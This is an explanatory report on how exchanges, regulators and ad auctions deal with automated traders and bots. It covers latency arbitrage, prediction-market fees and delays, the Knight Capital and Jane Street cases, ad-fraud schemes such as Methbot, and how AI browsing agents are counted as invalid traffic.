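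By the end of October, Kraken had applied the delay to 171 markets. It left out the ten most liquid perpetual futures to avoid slowing active takers there. No account is exempt, but the delay mostly protects automated makers from automated takers. People who post offers by hand gain very little, because they can't read the news and cancel an offer in 20 milliseconds.

American stock exchanges have had less freedom to do this. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates them, rejected a plan by the exchange company Cboe to delay only takers on one of its exchanges, because Cboe had not shown that the delay would not discriminate unfairly.

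American options exchanges sort customers by counting their orders. Their rules classify any customer who places more than 390 options orders a day, on average over a month, as a "professional", even an individual trading from home. The threshold equals one order per minute of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day. Professionals lose the priority that ordinary customers have in the queue and often pay higher fees. Like the New York racetracks' limit of six bets per second, the count is a rough guide to what a person could do by hand. It doesn't measure skill, so a program that makes money on 300 orders a day still counts as an ordinary customer.

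An order-to-trade limit caps the number of messages a trader can send for each trade it completes. A program that sends 10,000 messages to post and change orders but completes 20 trades has a ratio of 500 to 1. Large numbers of messages use up an exchange's computing capacity, and a high ratio can indicate orders that the trader never meant to complete. European Union rules require trading venues to set such limits. Venues often allow dealers more messages, because a dealer with quotes in hundreds of stocks has to update them whenever the market moves and can have a high ratio while doing what the exchange wants.

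Retail segmentation separates small investors, whom dealers want as customers, from other traders. Many American brokers send small investors' orders to wholesalers, trading firms that fill the orders away from the exchanges, often at slightly better prices than those quoted on the exchanges. Wholesalers can afford to offer these prices, and to pay many brokers for the orders, because small investors are seldom well informed. The traders left on the exchange may be worse off. In the Glosten–Milgrom example, the spread rises from 40 to 67 cents if half of the uninformed traders leave.

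Some exchanges run their own programmes to attract small investors' orders. The broker must attest that each order comes from a natural person and not from a trading algorithm or other computerised method. This is one of the few sorting rules in finance based directly on whether a machine made the decision, and the exchange relies on the broker's word. The attestation is a signal of identity, and brokers may find the rule hard to apply to a small investor who lets an AI agent choose the trades.

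### Races that last millionths of a second

The informed traders in Glosten and Milgrom's model know something that others don't, but fast traders can also profit from public news. Suppose a stock trades on two exchanges and its price jumps on one. For an instant, offers at the old price remain on the other exchange. The market makers who posted them try to cancel while other firms try to buy, and the exchange processes the messages one at a time. Profiting from this delay is called latency arbitrage, and buying at the old price is called sniping.

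When news makes a posted offer out of date, the market maker that posted it races to cancel it before other firms can trade against it. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim showed in 2015 that someone will profit from such a race even if all the firms see the news at the same moment and have identical equipment. If five equally fast firms take part and one of them posted the old offer, that firm has a one-in-five chance of cancelling in time. A slower maker loses every race. Because speed protects makers only partly, they have to widen their spreads to cover the losses.

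Ordinary market data don't show speed races between traders because a failed attempt to trade or cancel leaves the list of available offers unchanged. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2021), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill used a legal power of the British financial regulator to obtain every message sent to and from the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest listed companies. The sample contained 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. The exchange tells a firm when its message arrives too late, so these replies show which firms lost.

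Stocks of the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day each, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the exchange processed the winner's message first even though it had arrived later, because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

These races accounted for about 22% of trading volume. To measure what each was worth, the researchers compared the price in the race with the market price a short time later, as a markout does. An average race was worth only about £2, and the winner lost money in about a fifth of races when measured one second later. But with 537 races a day in each of 100 stocks, the total comes to more than £100,000 a day.

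The researchers estimate that latency arbitrage costs investors about 0.5 basis points of the value they trade, or 50 pence on a trade of £10,000. The spread was also small, at just over 3 basis points. Dividing their more exact figure of 0.53 by the spread suggests that ending latency arbitrage would make trading about 17% cheaper. They estimate that around $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets.

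The 17% figure comes from actual messages, but only from one exchange more than a decade ago. The $5 billion figure depends on other markets having similar races, which outsiders still can't easily check. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found orders arriving within microseconds of one another on the Chicago futures exchange CME and considers races the leading explanation, but the public feed leaves out the failed attempts that would confirm it.

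The London Stock Exchange could easily have identified the fast traders, since six firms won 82% of the races and the exchange knew which they were. But it had reasons to keep them. They were among its most active customers and had posted 42% of the offers that other firms took in races. Banning them would have removed many good prices along with the sniping.

### Changing the rules instead of the traders

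Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions to remove the advantage of speed without identifying anyone. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, treats them as simultaneous, and matches them all at a single price.

In a batch auction, a firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals gains from its speed only if news breaks in the last 10 microseconds of the interval. If the interval is a tenth of a second, this would happen about one time in 10,000. Faster equipment that pays off every minute in continuous trading would hardly ever pay off in a batch auction.

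Batch auctions also change who profits when an offer is out of date. Suppose a maker has offered 1,000 shares at $100 and public news raises their value to $101. In continuous trading, the fastest firm buys them for $100 each and makes $1,000. In a batch auction, several firms have time to bid for the shares, and a firm that bids $100.50 loses to one that bids $100.90. This competition pushes the price close to $101, and the maker receives that price even though it offered the shares at $100.

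Batch auctions target the advantage of speed and do little about private information. A trader who alone knows that a company is about to announce a takeover can still buy at $100, since nobody else has reason to bid more. The spread in the Glosten–Milgrom example would therefore remain, and traders who bring new information to the market could still trade on it.

### The case for fast traders

By the late 2000s, high-frequency trading firms had taken over from human dealers on most exchanges, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). The survey also cites evidence that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made prices more informative. A program can update thousands of quotes as news comes in, so it is less likely to lose money on an outdated price and can offer a narrower spread.

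Aquilina and colleagues accept that electronic trading has made markets cheaper on the whole, although most of the improvement seems to have come in its early years, before firms were competing over microseconds. They object to the race for speed, which they compare to a prisoner's dilemma, where each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off. If one firm pays for a faster connection, its rivals must pay too or be sniped more often. Once they have all paid, they are equally fast again, and investors bear the cost through the spread.

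It would be hard to keep the useful fast traders and exclude the others. Four of the six leading firms in London did a disproportionate share of the sniping, but a firm can post offers and snipe in the same stock on the same day. A rule that applies to orders, such as Kraken's delay, avoids the need to classify firms, but makers can use the extra time to withdraw honest offers. If an investor buys a large number of shares on several exchanges at once, makers on the delayed exchange may see the purchases elsewhere in time to cancel their offers.

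Exchanges also make money from speed by charging trading firms to place computers beside the exchange's own and to receive detailed data feeds. An exchange that moved to batch auctions would make these products less valuable, and its fastest customers could take their business elsewhere. Investors might save 17%, but the exchange, which has to make the decision, would bear much of the cost. This helps explain why continuous trading remains the norm more than ten years after batch auctions were proposed.

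### Trading bots on prediction markets

Prediction markets are exchanges for contracts that pay a set amount, such as $1, if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A $1 contract priced at 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. In September 2025, Polymarket, one of the two largest prediction markets, introduced contracts on whether the price of a cryptocurrency would rise over the next 15 minutes. It added five-minute contracts in February 2026.

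Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* reports that bots trading these contracts watched for small delays between Polymarket's prices and those on large cryptocurrency exchanges. If Bitcoin jumped, a bot could buy on Polymarket at the old odds.

Polymarket first responded by charging takers a fee on its 15-minute contracts from January 2026. The fee was highest, at 1.56%, when the odds were even (Polymarket, 2026). If a contract costs 50 cents but a move in Bitcoin has just raised the true probability to 50.5%, a bot that buys it expects to gain 1% before the fee and lose about half a per cent after it. If the true probability is 52%, the bot expects to gain about 2.4% after the fee. The fee therefore stops bots from exploiting small errors but not large ones, while customers with no advantage pay it every time. Polymarket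 gave part of the money to makers as rebates, and by the end of March it was charging fees in most of its categories.

Bots remained the largest group of takers by volume in these markets. *Faster, Shorter, More Automated* (Armani, 2026) classified the accounts that took offers on Polymarket between mid-February and mid-March. Automated accounts made up 62% of volume in the 15-minute markets and 55% in the five-minute ones, but only 31% in those lasting four hours or longer. In the five-minute markets, 6,189 bot accounts made 56 million trades, an average of about 9,000 each, while the 43,898 casual accounts averaged fewer than four. These figures all date from after the fee began, so they can't show whether it reduced bot trading, but it clearly did not drive bots out.

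Armani classified accounts entirely by how they traded. An account counted as a heavy bot if it made at least 10,000 trades in the month, on at least 20 days and in at least 20 different hours of the day. No person could easily do that alone. The lower category required only 1,000 trades over at least ten days, which a dedicated person might manage, particularly with an app that places trades with a single tap. Armani says trades made through such apps look the same as fully automated ones. Nobody has published a false positive rate for the method.

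Polymarket also delays takers on some cryptocurrency and financial contracts. It holds their orders for a fraction of a second before matching them and does not let them cancel in the meantime. Polymarket's *Predictions Changelog* (2026) shows how uncertain the right length is. The company cut the delay on cryptocurrency markets from 250 milliseconds to 50 on August 17, then raised it to 150 on September 4. It gave no reason for either change, but a longer delay protects makers better and makes trading less attractive to takers.

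In August, Polymarket also changed how the contracts pay out. It replaced the single price at the deadline with an average, and soon chose a 60-second average for five-minute contracts. If Bitcoin rises by 0.1% one second before the deadline, the final price rises by 0.1%, but the average rises by less than 0.002%. A trader who reacts to the jump a moment before everyone else therefore has much less to gain. Like a batch auction, the change reduces the reward for speed without requiring Polymarket to find the bots.

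Polymarket has raised the cost of some automated strategies while paying for others, and it does not seem to want fewer programs overall. Between May 2025 and June 2026, it raised the sustained limit on single orders from 3,000 to 120,000 per account every ten minutes. It also pays traders who keep competitive offers available, which suits software. In November 2026 it announced that it would refund 60% of fees to the highest tier of takers and eliminate the two lowest tiers.

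On Polymarket, delays meant to protect makers from better-informed takers may be protecting some of the best-informed traders on the exchange. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) examined 738,393 trades in five-minute Bitcoin contracts over about a day. Makers ended $45,300 ahead after fees, and ordinary accounts ended $66,700 behind. In the Glosten–Milgrom model, dealers know less than informed traders and need the spread to break even. Here, persistent makers earned 91.4% of their profit by holding contracts until they paid out, rather than by buying and selling at different prices beforehand. This suggests that the makers were good forecasters themselves, at least on that day.

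Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival and the larger of the two in the United States, has relied more on recruiting market makers. Kalshi's *Initial Market Maker Program Terms and Conditions* (2024) required participating firms to quote buying and selling prices continuously, within a maximum spread and for a minimum size. In return they received benefits that Kalshi says include reduced fees, different position limits and "enhanced access". InGame reports that Kalshi may also adjust a trade between two designated makers if faulty software caused it, while other customers normally have to accept the results of their mistakes.

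Exchanges are this generous to makers because makers can't protect themselves the way bookmakers do. How Gambling Works, a newsletter on the industry, points out that Kalshi's makers can't ban customers who take their out-of-date offers, and that competition limits how far they can widen their spreads. *Will Kalshi and Polymarket win over prop shops?* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reported in June 2026 that most professional market makers were still staying away because of patchy liquidity and legal concerns. Not all of Kalshi's payments are reserved for professionals, since its *Liquidity Incentive Program* also pays most of its regular American members for leaving useful offers on the exchange.

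Bloomberg's *Wall Street Gets a 3-Second Head Start Over Retail in Event Bets* (2025) reported in December that another exchange, Crypto.com, had begun to delay sports trades by three seconds for everyone except its market makers. The delay is partly a defence against courtsiding, but it applies equally to people watching at home. Kraken's delay depends on what an order would do, so a customer can avoid it by posting an offer, whereas Crypto.com's depends on who the customer is. Kalshi filed for the power to delay orders at about the same time but said it had not decided whether to use it.

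Ordinary customers seem to do poorly. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) estimates that takers on Kalshi lost $583.5 million between July 2021 and May 2026, or about 1.8% of the amount traded. The institute treats takers as ordinary users, although some are professionals. If those professionals made money, ordinary users lost more than the estimate. Davis-Diver, writing in *The American Prospect* in August 2026, cites a study in which takers lost an average of 1.12% per trade. Takers had made money in Kalshi's early days, before it had institutional market makers.

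That reversal is what one would expect if skilled traders had moved from taking other people's offers to making their own. But it does not prove that professional market makers caused the losses, because Kalshi also attracted many more casual customers and added sports contracts over the same period. Kalshi says that its own trading company, which also makes markets there, operates separately and receives no private information from the exchange.

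The Roosevelt Institute points out that prediction markets help the kind of skilled trader whom bookmakers exclude. Some companies now work in both bookmaking and prediction markets. Flutter, which owns the bookmaker FanDuel, reported $6 million of revenue from making prediction markets in the second quarter of 2026 and expected $50 million for the year.

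## How do financial regulators register, tag and bar trading algorithms?

Automated trading is legal, but the law requires owners to declare their programs to financial regulators, keep them under control and answer for what they do. Regulators therefore often don't need to work out which traders are programs. The declaration is a signal of identity, and some regulators combine it with a signal of manner, usually the number of orders an account sends.

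### What traders have to declare

The European Union's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human involvement. A firm that trades this way must notify its national regulator and the regulators of the exchanges it uses. It must also test its algorithms before using them in the live market and monitor them while they trade.

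Each order record has one code for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and another for the person or algorithm that carried it out. If a fund manager decides to buy a million shares and a program splits the purchase into thousands of small orders, the first code identifies the manager and the second identifies the program. A regulator investigating a sudden fall in prices can then find every order that one algorithm sent. The code doesn't show how the algorithm works, and a firm could enter a false one, though it would risk its licence.

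The United States has no general register of algorithms. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, proposed a register for some automated traders and access to their source code, but it withdrew the plan in 2020. American regulators rely more on brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires a broker to check every order before it reaches an exchange, using controls that the broker itself runs.

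India has extended tagging to people trading from home. Since April 2026, all brokers have had to ensure that every order from a customer's program carries an identifier. A customer whose program sends more than ten orders per second to an exchange must register the algorithm with that exchange through the broker. Slower programs share a generic identifier. The exchange can block a single identifier, which stops one faulty algorithm without closing the customer's account. The threshold is generous, since an account sending ten orders per second would pass the American options exchanges' limit of 390 orders a day in 39 seconds.

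China requires anyone who trades shares by program to report it before starting. Since July 2025 its stock exchanges have classed an account as high-frequency if it sends at least 300 orders and cancellations in a second or 20,000 in a day. The daily test is much easier to meet, since 20,000 messages over a four-hour trading day is an average of 1.4 per second. High-frequency accounts must report more about their systems, face closer monitoring and may have to pay higher fees. Since January 2026 the reporting duty has also applied to foreigners who buy mainland shares through Hong Kong. Bloomberg reported in the same month that futures exchanges in Shanghai and Guangzhou had told brokers to move clients' servers out of the exchanges' data centres, which takes away part of a fast trader's advantage.

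Chinese exchanges also punish declared traders for their effect on the market. In February 2024 they barred Lingjun, a large quantitative fund, from trading for three days because it had sold about 2.6 billion yuan of shares (some $360 million) within a minute of the opening. They objected to the size and speed of the selling and did not accuse the fund of deception.

### Limits and kill switches

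A pre-trade limit is a test that an order must pass before it leaves the firm or its broker. Suppose a broker rejects any order above $500,000 and any order that would take an algorithm's total position above $2 million. If a bug turns an order for 1,000 shares at $40 into one for a million shares, the order-size limit blocks it. If the bug instead sends the correct $40,000 order 100 times a second, every order passes the size limit, and only the position limit stops the program, after half a second.

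European rules require firms to have a kill switch, which cancels all of a firm's unexecuted orders and blocks new ones. The switch can't reverse completed trades, and it may leave the firm with a large position it was still hedging, so firms have some reason to hesitate before using it.

Knight Capital, one of the largest American market makers, had neither an effective position limit nor a procedure for stopping orders quickly. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, which still contained a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the signal that had once switched this function on. When the market opened on August 1, 2012, the eighth server began sending orders and didn't stop, because Knight had earlier moved the code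 that counted the shares it had already bought or sold.

In 45 minutes, Knight's program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million. The account holding these positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, a working limit would have stopped the program in less than a second.

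Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. When engineers responded, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and the old function started up there too. Unlike automatic limits, a kill switch would have helped only if someone had realized early enough that it was needed.

A firm's limits can partly fail. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and accidentally created a $444 billion order. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion, only 0.3% of the original total, before the trader cancelled the order. The error briefly pushed down European share prices, and British regulators fined the bank about £62 million.

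### The Jane Street case

Limits of this kind catch programs that malfunction. Jane Street, an American trading firm, is accused of manipulating an Indian share index with programs that worked as intended, which is harder to detect.

On July 3, 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) barred four Jane Street companies from the Indian market. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) reproduces the full order, which concerns index options, mainly on Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. A call option gains value when the index rises, and a put option gains value when it falls.

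SEBI's main example is January 17, 2024. Between 9:15 and 11:47 a.m., Jane Street bought bank shares and futures worth about $510 million at the exchange rate of July 2025. SEBI says this propped up the index, making calls expensive and puts cheap. Meanwhile, the firm sold calls and bought puts until it stood to gain from a fall about as much as if it had sold $3.8 billion of the shares. It sold the shares and futures over the rest of the day. It lost about $7 million on them and made about $86 million on the options.

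Such a scheme would be profitable because the options position is much larger than the shareholding. If the index falls by 1%, the $510 million of shares loses about $5 million, while the options position gains roughly $38 million. Trading in Bank Nifty options that day was also 353 times as large as trading in the shares, on a comparable measure, and 1.6 million people and firms took part. Most of them took the index as given, so anyone able to move share prices could change option prices for everyone.

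SEBI alleges this pattern on 15 days. It says that on another six, the firm pushed the index in one direction near the end of trading, when the options were about to expire. On July 10, 2024, Jane Street sold about $330 million of shares and futures in the last hour while holding options equivalent to a $5.2 billion bet that the index would fall. Those options paid out according to average prices over the final 30 minutes. Averaging, which Polymarket also uses, gives little protection against a trader large enough to keep selling throughout the averaging period.

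The exchange had warned Jane Street in February 2025 to stop trading in this way, and SEBI says the firm did it again in May. SEBI put the unlawful gains at 48.4 billion rupees, then about $567 million, and ordered the firm to deposit that sum. The trading ban would end once the firm paid, but SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025) says the order to refrain from manipulation remained. Jane Street paid, and SEBI cleared it to resume trading, according to Mudgill's *Jane Street market manipulation case* (2025). Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reports that the firm had still not resumed trading by October 2026.

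Jane Street denies manipulation. It told SEBI in 2024 that the share trades were meant to "manage overall delta" (delta measures how much a position gains or loses when the index moves). Its lawyer has since told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that the bank shares rose or fell regardless of what the firm did, and sometimes rose while it was selling.

The firm's appeal also relies on two earlier reviews, one by the exchange and one by SEBI's own surveillance department. The firm argues that both reviews cleared it and that SEBI withheld them (Joshi, 2025, *Inside Jane Street's SAT challenge against Sebi*). The exchange's review covered only a handful of shares in the first hour of trading, so it may provide little evidence about afternoon trading (Outlook Business, *Sebi vs Jane Street*).

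More than a year later, the tribunal has not ruled on whether manipulation took place. In September 2025 it told SEBI to pause its personal hearings with the firm, which delayed any final order, Asianet Newsable reported. The two sides have since argued about evidence. Jane Street wants full order logs, including who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI says this is irrelevant because it doesn't allege collusion, and its lawyers called the amount of data requested "absurd", according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026). The tribunal heard the arguments and reserved its decision on October 21, 2026 (Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) gives both sides). That decision will settle only which records the firm can see, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

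### Skill or manipulation?

A skilled trader profits by predicting prices and a manipulator by moving them, but their results look the same. Some people object to the skill itself. Fortune (2025) quoted an Indian fund manager, Deven Choksey, who welcomed SEBI's order against Jane Street and complained that algorithms were creating inequality because "institutions have an edge". SEBI, however, stated in the order that profits are no indication of illegality, and the unlawful gains it alleges up to March 2025 are only about an eighth of what Jane Street made in India over the period it examined.

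SEBI ranked Jane Street's trading days by profit on Bank Nifty options, took the top 30 and searched for suspicious patterns on the days in that group when options expired. Selecting days by profit is a sensible way to find cases, but it can't show how often the same trading pattern lost money. If Jane Street also bought in the morning and sold in the afternoon on many losing days, the trades would look less like a reliable way to control the index.

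The order's main argument is that the share trades made no economic sense by themselves because they lost money. But a hedge, a trade that offsets the risk of another, can also lose money by itself. A firm that holds a bearish options position and buys shares to reduce its risk will lose on the shares whenever the options pay off. It will also want to sell the shares by the close, when the options expire and there is nothing left to hedge. Buying in the morning and selling in the afternoon is therefore consistent with both the order's account and hedging.

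The size of the trades fits hedging less well. Jane Street's purchases covered only about a seventh of its options position, so it was still betting heavily on a fall. It could reply that it kept the hedge small because a full one was impractical, since buying $3.8 billion of shares and futures would have amounted to about 30% of the day's trading in them. But that does not explain why the firm wanted such a large bet in the first place.

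SEBI also measured how aggressively Jane Street traded by adding up the difference between the price of each of the firm's trades and the price of the trade before it. In shares of ICICI Bank, the firm's purchases on the morning of January 17 pushed the price up by 1,653 rupees on this measure, and everyone else's trades pushed it down by 1,659. The share cost only about 1,000 rupees and fell by about 6 overall.

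Such huge totals can arise without any lasting effect on the price. Suppose dealers sell a share at 100.10 rupees and buy it at 100.00. If one trader buys from them, another then sells to them, and this happens 1,000 times, the buyer's total is +100 rupees even though the price ends where it started. SEBI's figures are good evidence that Jane Street was willing to pay more to buy quickly, but poor evidence of where the index would have been without its trades, which is what the firm disputes.

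The two accounts differ on whether Jane Street would have made the same share trades if those trades had no effect on the index. It may never be possible to establish this from order records alone. It could be possible from the firm's internal messages and the instructions in its programs, which a regulator can demand from a company it licenses.

Manipulation doesn't require exceptional skill, either. In September 2026 SEBI acted against two related Indian companies that had allegedly used alternating futures trades to distort the prices of smaller stocks and profit on options, according to *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

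### Why declaration works in finance

Registration is practical partly because there are few firms to register. According to SEBI's order, 2.5% of the 11,219 foreign portfolio investors in March 2024, or about 280, traded by algorithm. A regulator can correspond with each of them. By contrast, Armani counted thousands of bot accounts in Polymarket's five-minute markets alone. India can extend its rules to the much larger number of retail traders only because their orders pass through brokers, which could lose their licences for letting untagged programs through.

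Regulators also have nearly complete records. SEBI could reconstruct Jane Street's trading minute by minute because the shares, futures and options all traded on the same exchange under named accounts. If the firm had bought the shares in one country and the options in another, each regulator would have seen only half of the pattern, and neither half is suspicious by itself.

The other requirement is an owner with something to lose. SEBI treated four companies, based in India, Singapore and Hong Kong, as one trader. It had first identified them partly from the janestreet.com address they gave when opening their accounts. A group that wanted to hide would have used different addresses. Jane Street also kept an average of about $1.8 billion in Indian government bonds as security for its trading, so SEBI had assets within reach when it demanded the deposit. An anonymous trader with a few thousand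 dollars in cryptocurrency could open another account after being barred.

Even with these advantages, SEBI was slow to notice. It began its inquiry in April 2024 after press reports about a lawsuit in which Jane Street accused former employees and a rival firm of stealing a secret Indian options strategy. By then, 11 of the 21 days on which SEBI alleges manipulation had passed.

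## How do advertising auctions handle fake audiences and skilled bidders?

Indian regulators knew which companies to write to about Jane Street, but an online advertising auction sells the attention of a visitor who often has no account with any of the companies involved and may not be a person.

When someone opens a news page, software on the page sends an advertising exchange a request to fill an empty space. The exchange then sends a bid request to buying platforms, which are companies that bid on behalf of advertisers. The bid request describes the space and includes the exchange's information about the visitor, such as device type and rough location. Each platform's program estimates what the view is worth to its clients and replies with a bid. The exchange picks a winner and the advertisement appears, all within a fraction of a second. Bidders quote prices per thousand views, so a bid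 of $5 offers half a cent for one view.

Advertising auctions run too fast for people to bid in, so every bidder is a program. Exchanges allow this, but they try to exclude programs that pose as viewers. Such a program only needs to pass for a person, because a site's owner earns money from each fake view that goes undetected.

### What counts as an invalid view

Invalid traffic is advertising views or clicks that do not come from real people with a real interest. The industry's main rulebook for finding it is the *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) from the Media Rating Council, an American body that audits companies that measure audiences.

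The standard divides invalid traffic into two categories. A company can find general invalid traffic with lists and simple checks, according to Oracle's guide for advertisers. One list contains the names that known bots give when they request a page, and another contains the internet addresses of data centres, where few people browse. Sophisticated invalid traffic takes more analysis to find, such as looking for inconsistencies in a browser's technical details or in how a visitor scrolls and clicks. Every accredited company must filter general invalid traffic, but filtering the sophisticated kind is optional.

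The council avoids the word "fraud" because it implies intent. An advertisement shown to a program that archives web pages is wasted, even though the program wasn't built to cheat anyone.

A company can filter invalid traffic before the bid or after the advertisement has run. Suppose an advertiser buys a million views at $5 per thousand, for $5,000, and 4% of those views come from bots. Filtering before the bid saves the advertiser $200. Filtering afterwards removes the 40,000 bot views from the count, but the advertiser has to recover the $200 already paid for them.

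The Media Rating Council requires companies to filter out bot views after an advertisement is served. It does not require them to do so beforehand and advises caution with earlier filtering, even though that looks better for the advertiser. The council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) argues that refusing to serve an advertisement reveals to a bot's operator that the bot was detected, so the filter becomes less effective over time. Early filtering can also hide which sites attract the most bots, since the blocked views never appear in reports. Some companies compromise by marking a view as invalid in advance and serving the advertisement anyway. This keeps the operator from learning that the bot was detected, but somebody has to pay for the wasted view.

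### Methbot and 3ve

According to the US Department of Justice, the operators of Methbot, an advertising fraud scheme, rented more than 1,900 servers in data centres between 2014 and 2016 and used them to load advertisements on fabricated web pages. The pages posed as more than 5,000 genuine sites, and programs on the servers imitated people browsing from home. A court sentenced the group's leader, Aleksandr Zhukov, to ten years in prison in 2021.

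The second scheme, 3ve, ran partly on home computers. Its operators used malware to control more than 1.7 million machines. A list of data-centre addresses is little use against this, because the visits come from homes, where a real person may be using the same computer. American authorities charged the operators in 2018 and seized the domains used to control the network.

Prosecutors said that advertisers lost more than $7 million to Methbot and more than $29 million to 3ve. White Ops, the security company that exposed Methbot, had estimated in 2016 that Methbot was making $3 million to $5 million a day. At that rate, it would have made $7 million within three days. Prosecutors count only losses they can document, so the true loss may be higher. Still, the gap is a reason to be cautious about fraud estimates from companies that sell fraud protection.

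Methbot also misrepresented what it was selling, a problem with a simpler solution. In 2017 the IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for the industry, introduced ads.txt, a public file in which a site's owner lists the companies and accounts authorised to sell its ad space. If a bid request offers space on a newspaper's site through an account not listed in the newspaper's file, the buyer can refuse it. The file helps buyers verify the seller but contains no information about the viewer, so it can't stop a bot from visiting the newspaper's real site.

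### Why known bots still saw advertisements

Some troublesome bots make little or no effort to hide. In March 2025 Adalytics, an advertising research firm, reported that brands' advertisements had repeatedly reached bots that identified themselves as bots or operated from known data centres. Some of the brands said they were spending millions of dollars a year on services meant to avoid bots. The 240-page report drew on more than 1,000 terabytes of traffic from 2019 to 2025 and focused on three bots, according to MediaCat's *One question that haunts every marketer*.

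One of them, HTTP Archive, had been on the industry's list of known bots since 2013. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who reviewed the findings, told PPC Land that missing such bots was like failing to recognise a sock puppet holding a sign saying it was one. The comparison fits the other two less well because they did not identify themselves as bots when requesting pages and were not on the list.

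The verification firms DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science both disputed the report. DoubleVerify denied that advertisers pay for such views, according to Agency Reporter's *DoubleVerify rebuts inaccurate & misleading adalytics report*. The Media Rating Council pointed out that verification firms only supply lists and warnings, and that buying platforms and exchanges decide whether to act on them. A platform can check a visitor's internet address, browser name and device against the firm's list, or check none of them. An advertisement can therefore reach a bot even when the firm has recognised it, as in cases PPC Land describes.

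This defence explains how the failure could happen, but it doesn't help the advertiser much. The council audits the verification firms' lists, but not the bills or the platforms' decisions to serve advertisements. An advertiser can therefore buy an accredited filter without any assurance that anyone applies it.

Adalytics had good evidence that the advertisements reached bots and weaker evidence that advertisers lost money. Its clients' records suggested that they had been billed, but AdExchanger noted that it was unclear whether affected advertisers ultimately paid or were compensated. Buyers also told AdExchanger that they pay the verification firms a share of the price for filtering before the bid, regardless of what happens to the view.

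Nobody has an independent count of the bots that the filters miss. PPC Land reports that DoubleVerify's published rate of fraud and sophisticated invalid traffic on North American desktop computers was 0.9%, down 48% in a year. That rate covers only what the firm detects, so it would also fall if bots became harder to detect. Confidence in the industry's certificates has weakened. *Old locks, new thieves* (Dhalluin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Google and The Trade Desk, a large ad-buying platform, had stepped back from certification by the Trustworthy Accountability Group, the anti-fraud body that maintains the data-centre list.

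### AI agents in the audience

AI browsing agents are harder to classify. Suppose someone asks an agent to find and buy running shoes, and the agent loads a page with a shoe advertisement. No person sees the advertisement, but a real customer wants shoes, and the agent may consider the offer.

For now, the industry mostly counts such a view as invalid. HUMAN Security (formerly White Ops) classifies agents that declare themselves as general invalid traffic and undeclared automation as sophisticated invalid traffic. It filters out tens of millions of AI-related bid requests a week. Because declared agents are easy to exclude and undeclared ones count as people unless someone detects them, sites that earn money from advertising have little reason to want agents to declare themselves.

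The rules may change. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) lists "human-involved" agent views as a grey area, and Rijo (2026), in *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards*, reports that the council's draft standards are due in early 2027. In August 2026, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, planned to publish a framework that November on the related question of how to credit purchases that AI influenced (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *IAB drafts AI advertising measurement framework*). An opinion article in AdExchanger argues that the term "invalid traffic" no longer fits agents that act for real people.

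The council also worries about harm to publishers. Suppose a site has 9,000 views by people and 1,000 by AI crawlers, so 10% of its traffic is invalid. If the crawlers' visits triple, the share rises to 25%, and an advertiser that avoids sites above 20% will drop this one, even though its human audience is the same size.

Estimates of AI traffic depend heavily on what is counted. According to MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*, HUMAN says about 2% of the traffic it observed came from agents, meaning software acting on a person's behalf. DoubleVerify (2025) attributed 16% of general invalid traffic in late 2024 to bots linked to AI tools, such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot, but these are mainly crawlers that collect text. In a later DoubleVerify study, AI bots made 15% of the clicks in unprotected campaigns. None of these figures measures how many agents passed as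 people.

### Charging skilled bidders more

Exchanges have little reason to ban skilled bidders, because these programs pay for every view they win and bid high for visitors they recognise as valuable. Other advertisers bear part of the cost, through adverse selection. Suppose a tenth of visitors are worth $14 per thousand views to a car maker and the rest are worth $4, an average of $5. The car maker can't tell them apart, so it bids $5 for everyone. If a better-informed bidder takes all the valuable visitors, the car maker wins only views worth $4 per thousand.

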